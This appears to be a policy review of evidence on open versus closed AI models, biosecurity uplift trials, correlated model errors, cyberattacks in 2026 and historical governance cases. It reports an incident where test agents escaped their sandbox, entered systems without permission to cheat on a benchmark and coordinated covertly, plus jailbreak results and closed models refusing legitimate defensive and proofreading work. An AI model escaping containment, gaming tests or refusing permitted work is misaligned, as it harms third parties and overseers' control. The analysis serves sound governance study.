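For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at the research organizations SecureBio and RAND to reexamine the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks in November 2026. One core task began with planning that participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as planning correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

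Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for this task. If all of them had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed it, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who plan well may also be better at the hands-on work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

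Other evidence suggests that the 2025 result may be out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real attacks. None of the novices in the trial used a late-2026 model, so neither the trial nor the reanalysis can show whether such models are safe or dangerous in a novice's hands. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and still cites the 2025 trial. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers.

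The effect on computer-based work was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With mid-2025 models, the novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. They beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better by themselves, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. However, the groups were small, and Zhang and colleagues did not test laboratory skills.

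Neither trial compared open models with closed ones, so neither directly tested whether closing models prevents misuse. Yet about 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards on closed models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Closing a model's weights therefore gives little protection unless its developer also strengthens the safeguards.

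### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Published weights would be less useful to terrorists if the model had never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several fairly small models on the rest. The models learned much less about the dangerous topics and performed no worse on unrelated ones. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge through further training, the filtering held up more than ten times as long as protections added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

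Filtering requires deciding which documents in a vast collection are dangerous, and some dangerous ones will slip through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of a model. During training, documents labeled as belonging to that subject change only that part, which the developer can delete afterward. In small models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject, this worked better than filtering when some of the labels were wrong. Restoring the deleted knowledge also took several times as much training as restoring knowledge removed by an earlier unlearning method applied after training.

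If this works in large models, a developer could publish weights without the dangerous part and offer the complete model to screened researchers. Developers could then decide on openness separately for each subject, and someone who fears biological terrorism could support open weights for everything else. This would be harder for cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

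Removing knowledge also doesn't stop a developer from publishing a complete model, so the argument for a common rule on releases remains. A developer that removes dangerous knowledge before publication can still keep the complete model for itself, so removal is less reassuring to someone who fears the developer than to someone who fears terrorists.

### Whether different developers' models make the same mistakes

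Having several developers adds more safety the more independently their systems fail. Nobody can yet measure how often advanced systems from different companies become misaligned together, but researchers can measure how often existing models get the same questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

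Whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how often they shared errors. After Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first leaderboard, and about seven points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more. On the first leaderboard, two models well above average in accuracy agreed on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models. If that pattern continues, the most capable models will also be the least useful as checks on each other.

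The 33% baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would choose those too. An exam's answer key may also contain mistakes. Two good models that both correctly answer a question with a wrong key would appear to share an error, which could partly explain why accurate models seem so alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing models' forecasts with those of people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. Earlier research usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten such models only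 about 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

If two developers each had a 5% chance of a misalignment failure, and those failures were as correlated as these forecasting errors, both would fail 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.25% if the failures were independent. The chance of at least one failure would be 6.1%, compared with 9.8% under independence. Correlation this strong would therefore weaken both the case for having many developers and the case for merging them.

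Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it approved the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it would have got wrong. If one company's AI inspected another's, it would miss flaws the two shared, and a weaker inspector could raise false alarms about a better system.

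Shared exam errors are weak evidence of shared misalignment, though. Models may get the same questions wrong because they learned from the same texts, whereas their goals could depend more on how each company trains them afterward. In the race game, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% to 83% across models from different companies, which suggests that models with similar knowledge can still behave quite differently. But the two small OpenAI models also differed greatly, at 17% and 54%, so a single company can produce variety too. Counting companies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how differently their systems behave when the goal is to have independent checks.

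### What experiments of this size can measure

A catastrophe may require only one success in thousands of attempts, and small experiments are bad at measuring rare successes. If 1 in 1,000 would-be attackers succeeds without AI and 2 in 1,000 succeed with it, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly 300 times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers can measure single steps with far fewer people, but then they have to make assumptions about how the steps combine and whether an attacker could also get the materials and avoid the police.

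Experiments are more useful for narrowing disagreements over assumptions among people who fear the same threat. Commey's ranking of release policies, for example, depends heavily on how much harm opportunists could do with an open model. A new laboratory trial with late-2026 models, including open ones, would help to estimate this. If novices still gained almost nothing from the models, even someone very afraid of pandemics would have less reason to support closing them, while a large gain would strengthen the case for closure even for someone who usually favors openness.

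A similar test for racing would randomly assign people to groups of two, three or five, keep the payoffs comparable, and make one player's accident reduce everyone's payoff. It would show whether people take more risks when they have more rivals, but not whether a company with billions of dollars at stake would behave like a volunteer playing for £2.

None of these experiments provides much evidence about concentration of power. For example, a game in which volunteers play presidents can't show whether an army would obey a president who had replaced most of its soldiers with machines.

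## Evidence from deployed systems and recent events

Real events involve the companies, attackers and governments that experiments leave out. But nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 under different rules to see what would have changed, so an event can at most make a particular claim about control easier or harder to believe.

### How far behind open models are

Keeping models closed can restrict a dangerous capability only until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long closed developers can restrict a capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score to when the open-weight model's weights were published.

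The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Period or model | Ability | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
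| January–May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 95 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 4, 2026 | General | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | General | 93 days | Raschka |

The last two rows describe the same model. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so its size depends on when it is measured. If no open model had surpassed Kimi K3 between late July and November 4, the gap would have risen from 95 days to about 195 and then dropped to 64. It would have averaged nearly five months over that period, even though neither model was that far behind when it was released.

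Trend lines through such data are unreliable. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through one popular index and found that the gap would close on December 3. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average gap over 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the gap was 93 days.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had looked as if it might close the gap between Chinese and American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 then beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. On a broader index it scored 57, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

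K3's hacking ability was much further behind. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When the evaluators gave the models 41 known software flaws to exploit, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times. A general index can therefore be a poor guide to misuse. It can also understate a model's hacking ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the leading open model before K3, was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking.

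In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind closed models, and probably six, partly because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. He added that the months are "denser" than they used to be. When closed models improve faster, a four-month gap means a larger difference in what attackers can do.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones that are already public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That matters little if the threat is terrorists, who don't have the private models either. But if the threat is a company or government with exclusive capabilities, the relevant gap is between the leader's internal model and everyone else's, which outsiders can't measure.

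### What a few months of restriction bought

In April 2026, Anthropic provided a fairly direct test of restriction by giving only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

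In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also has strong abilities of this kind. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, also found that the safeguards of recent Chinese open models barely interfered with their tests.

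The restriction therefore gave defenders four or five months. In Commey's mathematical model, a five-month head start gives defenders about a 55% chance of deploying protection in time if deployment takes about five months on average, or 16% if it takes two years. A few months may help protect browsers and operating systems, but they help much less with a hospital's old equipment.

Defenders must also get fixes to users quickly after finding flaws. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix reveals that a flaw existed, so a defender who repairs software slowly can help an attacker who has a capable model. This favors giving defenders early access,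 but they waste the head start if they use it only to find flaws.

One careful company could not have kept the capability closed for longer, because it had no control over Z.ai. A longer delay would have required a common rule that included Chinese developers, or a way to slow them down. The episode is evidence that restriction can delay the spread of a capability a little, and evidence against any plan that depends on American companies keeping a capability to themselves for years.

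### The attacks of autumn 2026

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls some of the predictions that advocates on both sides had made by October about what an open model like Mythos would do. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert, who favors open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed.

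A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still stands by most of what he wrote, but he says he is nervous about it and that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting turbulence. The public damage by the end of October was worse than Lambert had predicted but far less than Wiblin had feared.

The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities is an ambiguous measure, since it rises when either defenders or attackers search harder. Figures on break-ins are more worrying. *Double Trouble*, published by Nippon.com in November 2026, reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the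 total doesn't show how many.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) summarizes findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that some attackers used cheap open models and others bought illicitly resold access to other models. Keeping weights closed would have affected only the first group. The developer of a closed model can cut off resold accounts when it finds them and check more carefully who its customers are, but resellers can try again under another name. How much a ban on open weights would have helped depends on how many of the attackers using open models would have switched to resold access.

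Price makes switching less attractive. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. The difference would matter to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets.

The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That fits the argument for resilience better than the one for nonproliferation. It doesn't show that organizations will become resilient, because these practices were available before September and many organizations hadn't adopted them.

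Attackers may not need their own AI model. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, *The Record* reported in November. One step was hijacking an AI tool that Binance was running. Withholding model weights from North Korea would not have prevented that step, and Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed by *The Jerusalem Post*, argued that the other steps didn't need AI.

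Events in the autumn also tested Scott Alexander's claim that hacking would give governments enough warning to act. Governments noticed, but they hadn't banned open weights by early December. Alexander expected billions of dollars of damage to bring a strong response, and the Binance theft alone exceeded that. The theft may have been a poor trigger because cryptocurrency exchanges have lost money to hackers for years, and open models weren't clearly responsible. Governments that wait for a disaster with an obvious cause may miss warnings with several causes.

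### A closed model that attacked another company

The most serious misalignment incident of the year involved a model that nobody outside its developer could use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models escaped and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, played a smaller part.

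The models were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents kept looking for answers to these 198 tasks in places they had no permission to enter. Some recognized in their written reasoning that breaking into Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized, but continued anyway. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their scores.

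OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. People who fear misalignment or misuse usually want such tests, and most proposals for a common rule include mandatory testing. The incident shows that a rule requiring dangerous tests must also require safe places to run them.

It took OpenAI nearly eight weeks to respond properly. The models first reached the internet on May 26, and an internal team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems within days and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on July 19, which connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

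This is bad evidence for the claim that closed development is safe because one developer can watch its model and switch it off. OpenAI did eventually switch the model off, but it first had to understand what it was seeing, and an outsider with much less information about the model published before OpenAI did. The episode resembles the failure Kokotajlo expected from secret projects, in which a small group misses a problem that others might have caught.

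The incident is weaker evidence against closed weights themselves. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. If the weights had been public, other people could still be running the model without the safeguards. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

The incident also bears on whether AI systems would check or help each other. OpenAI hadn't enabled the agents to communicate, but they found ways to do so, divided up the work and shared what they learned. When one agent told the others to wait, they did. They sometimes got in each other's way, and OpenAI describes them as far from a perfectly coherent intelligence. None of this required a shared long-term plan, which supports Cotra's view that systems with different tasks may cooperate against the people in charge. But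 all the agents came from one company, so the incident doesn't show whether a rival's model would have joined in, though the AI that raised the alarm at Hugging Face did not.

Outsiders learned most of this from OpenAI, which published its first account (2026) on July 21. Three days later, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller disclosure. The full report appeared on August 26, together with an independent investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Five weeks is reasonably quick for a complicated investigation, but OpenAI decided what to hand over and when, and a company under less public pressure might have decided differently.

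### Whether defenders need open models

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by an attacker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the closed models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what usually takes days. This also kept the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, inside the company.

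Advocates of open models emphasized this incident. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it infuriating that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's models to help defend itself against an attack by those models. He argues that restrictions on closed models may be making people less safe, since attackers can freely use Chinese alternatives that have no such restrictions.

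Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion when it turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, to reconstruct what had happened. This was a narrower role than some headlines implied. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises having a capable model ready on one's own computers before an attack.

GLM-5.2 was also four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. For this job, whether the model would comply with Hugging Face's requests mattered more than whether it was the most capable. If that is typical, defenders could do much of their work with open models that are too weak to build the most dangerous new attacks, and publishing the strongest models would help defenders less than the incident suggests.

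Screened access to closed models could have solved the same problem. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions. But defenders have to join before they need it, and they have to trust the provider. Hugging Face would have been sending evidence about an attack to the company whose models had carried it out, although nobody knew that yet. An open model avoids both problems but is equally available to attackers.

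Hugging Face is also an unusual defender because it has AI experts and plenty of computing power. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, says the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts his view with that of a critic named Papadatos, who says criminals can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims, in which case open models help the strongest defenders most.

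*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), in The Record, summarizes a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees on the growing use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar their use in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommend building up American open models. They see a foreign state as the threat, and they want to change who publishes the weights rather than end openness.

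Under such a rule, a power company that couldn't use Chinese models would have to use an open model nearly three months further behind, or depend on a closed provider whose safeguards might refuse its requests during an attack. Raschka found that on December 3, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If GLM-5.2 is a fair guide, three months may not matter much for analyzing an intrusion. The chairs' warning about dependence is also easier to accept than a general case against open weights, because a company that already runs its own models can replace a Chinese one with an American one when a good one exists.

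### When the government controls access

Central oversight of a closed model can be very fast. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm describes the order, issued under export controls, as an escalation. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

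*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government was concerned about a cybersecurity risk identified by researchers at Amazon, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards against it. The government's check on the company worked fairly well, since officials stopped a release, named the problem and withdrew once the company had dealt with it. No government could have done the same with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

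The way it happened is less reassuring to someone who fears concentrated power. Anthropic negotiated in private with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, weeks after filing for a stock market listing and with a valuation above $900 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported from Bloomberg's sources. It had a great deal to lose by resisting. On June 26, four days before the controls ended, the government allowed selected government organizations to use Mythos 5 again, which gave officials a model that the public didn't have. They may have needed it for defense, and four days of access doesn't amount to a coup. But a longer version of the same arrangement would be the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

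The threat of further export controls can also persist after the order is lifted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Willison believes that fear of further export controls makes American companies restrict their models more than they otherwise would, and says that Fable 5 refused to proofread his article about the Hugging Face incident. If he is right, government pressure contributed to the refusals that led defenders to use a Chinese model.

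Four months before the Fable 5 order, another part of the government, the Department of War, had pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

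In this dispute, the company acted as a check on a government that wanted fewer limits on its own power. This supports Forethought's argument against a single project, because such a project would have been too close to the government to refuse in public and then sue. The dispute also shows the limits of having several companies. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which Sam Altman said kept similar restrictions. If it does, two companies insisted on roughly the same limits, and the department gained little by switching. If the restrictions are weaker in practice, the department found a more willing partner, which is easier when there are more companies to ask. Outsiders will struggle to tell which happened, since much of the work is classified.

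The two episodes complicate the case for strong central oversight to reduce misalignment or misuse. Within one year, the executive branch used its leverage over a single company first to demand fewer restrictions and then to demand more. A law that set out in advance what the government may require, and let a court review each order quickly, would let the government act almost as fast as it did with the Fable 5 order and would make the February pressure harder to apply.

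The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. By August it had a framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, which reportedly didn't cover open ones. An accord of September 29 provides for safety audits, but Gan doubts that they will slow the race. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the government little new formal power and the public little protection against a company that declines to take part. A company might hesitate to decline after what happened to Fable 5 in June, but that kind of pressure depends on the mood of officials and doesn't bind them.

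Congress and the European Union are considering stronger rules. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which a House Democrat and a House Republican proposed in response to the Hugging Face incident. The act would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their systems. That ability would have helped in July only after someone at OpenAI understood the problem.

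The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The two rivals had the same kind of failure in the same year, which is weak evidence that developers' failures are correlated.

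The European Commission is independent of the US government, and its powers come from a published law. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is much closer to divided oversight than anything the White House has arranged. It is unclear whether the act covers the models that worry people most, because some lawyers think its research exemption includes internal testing. If so, the act might not cover a case like OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for release and did its damage during a test.

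## Historical cases

No arrangement for controlling AI in 2026 has lasted long enough to show how it would work over decades. Older cases have known outcomes, and they show whether people who feared the same danger chose the same arrangement.

### One owner for the world's uranium

Early in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials feared an arms race that would end in nuclear war. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, asked a board of consultants how to prevent this. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board. Atomic Archive reproduces the board's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

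The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but they concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as countries ran their own atomic industries. A country could legally enrich uranium for power stations, and inspectors would have to work out whether some of it was going into bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed an international authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would license countries and companies to carry out the safe ones. A national enrichment plant would then be a violation whatever its purpose, which would make the inspectors' job much simpler.

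Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. A bigger obstacle was that other countries would have to accept intrusive inspections before the United States gave up its bombs. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls the American commitment to do so a "pinky promise". The Soviet Union demanded a rewrite, and the talks dragged on until it tested its own bomb in 1949.

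Some Americans also disliked the idea of international control. According to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Secretary of State James Byrnes thought it foolish to give up such a military advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and concluded that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

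The system that followed was close to the one the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear industries that countries run themselves, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later obliged most countries without bombs to accept its inspections. Nine countries had nuclear weapons by 2006, far fewer than could have built them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. It is impossible to know whether a single owner would have done better.

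The same fear of nuclear war therefore supported both a world monopoly and a system of national industries under inspection. The main change between the two was in the Soviet Union's bargaining position. Signore Galilei concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Both lessons are plausible, but they rest on one negotiation between two countries that were becoming enemies, over terms that favored one of them.

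The consultants' objection to inspection is still useful for comparing AI treaties. Under MIRI's draft, nobody may train a frontier model, so inspectors who found a very large training run would know it was a violation. Plan A lets several companies keep training up to a limit, so inspectors would have the harder task of judging what each permitted data center was doing. A similar problem led the consultants to propose a single owner.

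The comparison with AI fails in at least three ways. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had already seen two cities destroyed when Baruch spoke, and governments may have to act on AI before any such demonstration. The United States had three years between Baruch's speech and the Soviet test, whereas MIRI's researchers put the American lead in AI at around six months. The computing power needed for a given AI capability also keeps shrinking, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

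### A satellite consortium as a model for AGI

A smaller group of friendly countries might agree more easily. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that the United States and eight allies found a project, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and forbid frontier training outside the project. The allies would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply parts of the chip industry. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group because he hopes this would make China more willing to join later.

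Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a proposed model for governing AGI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States shared a technology it could have deployed alone. American officials wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. They created an international monopoly instead, which the United States largely controlled. Congress authorized the plan in August 1962, the members signed interim agreements in 1964, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969.

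| Term | Intelsat in 1964 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1%, never less than 50.5% | 52% |
| Most decisions | The US had enough votes alone | The US has enough votes alone |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Two thirds of votes, and two thirds of founding members |
| Final terms | Took effect in 1973 and capped the US at 40% | Due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

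Major decisions would include deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting the rules that keep it from being loyal to one country or person. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the shares between them. Another 10% would go to countries that had agreed not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it appears to. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds threshold alone. The only remaining obstacle would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which the voting rules in MacAskill's draft treaty don't mention.

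MacAskill also relies on physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, with six founders needed to unlock them. These measures are meant to guard against the United States trying to seize the project after it has built AGI. They would work only if the other founders noticed the attempt in time, because a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run.

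MacAskill expects a multinational project to be less likely than a purely American one to produce a dictatorship, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks, and because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, which makes a group of them safer than a single leader. He also thinks the project would be more legitimate and would share its benefits more widely. Pooled resources might give it a longer lead, which would leave time to pause at dangerous moments and reduce the pressure to build dangerous weapons.

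He concedes that the project would be more bureaucratic and could fall behind its competitors or make an incompetent mistake that leads to an AI takeover. More countries would also have secrets to protect. The project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would. It would also be less likely than a United Nations project to include China, and leaving China out could lead to a race or a war. He tentatively considers it the best feasible option, but Forethought writes in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it doesn't plan to pursue the work further.

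In an earlier analysis, Forethought tentatively recommended against a single Western project, largely out of the same fear of concentrated power. The two recommendations can be reconciled because that analysis compared one project with several companies, while MacAskill claims his plan reduces the risk of dictatorship compared with a project owned by one government. Someone who fears dictatorship could prefer several companies to his plan, and his plan to a national project. The number of developers they favor would then depend on which options they expect to remain politically possible.

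Intelsat had a much easier task than an AGI project would. The Soviet Union set up a competing satellite network in 1971, and it did no harm, whereas a competing AGI project would undo much of the benefit of a monopoly. Intelsat could remain mostly commercial because armies had their own satellites, but a similar division is unlikely for AGI. The United States also accepted weaker final terms in advance because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. If AGI made that lead grow, the allies might be unable to enforce the promise to renegotiate. Before that point, they have more leverage than they had in 1964 because making the most advanced chips requires Dutch machines.

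### One regulator or several

An international body could also regulate AI without building it, which would leave open how many developers there are. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, climate and arms agreements to ask whether one global institution or many should oversee AI.

A single institution can keep rules consistent. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. One environmental treaty was therefore undermining others, and countries took nearly thirty years to agree on a fix. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Taking part in a single body also costs less,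 which matters to poor countries and charities that can't send experts to a dozen meetings.

The most serious objection for AI is that large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. MIRI's researchers estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 4,000-fold during a 91-month negotiation. Intelsat was quick partly because the United States invited few countries and postponed the hardest questions.

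A central body is also a single target for lobbyists. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. A system of several bodies collapses only if all of them fail at once, and people make the same argument for having several AI developers. Correlated failures weaken both arguments. A large company or country can afford to lobby every body, which would make their failures correlated.

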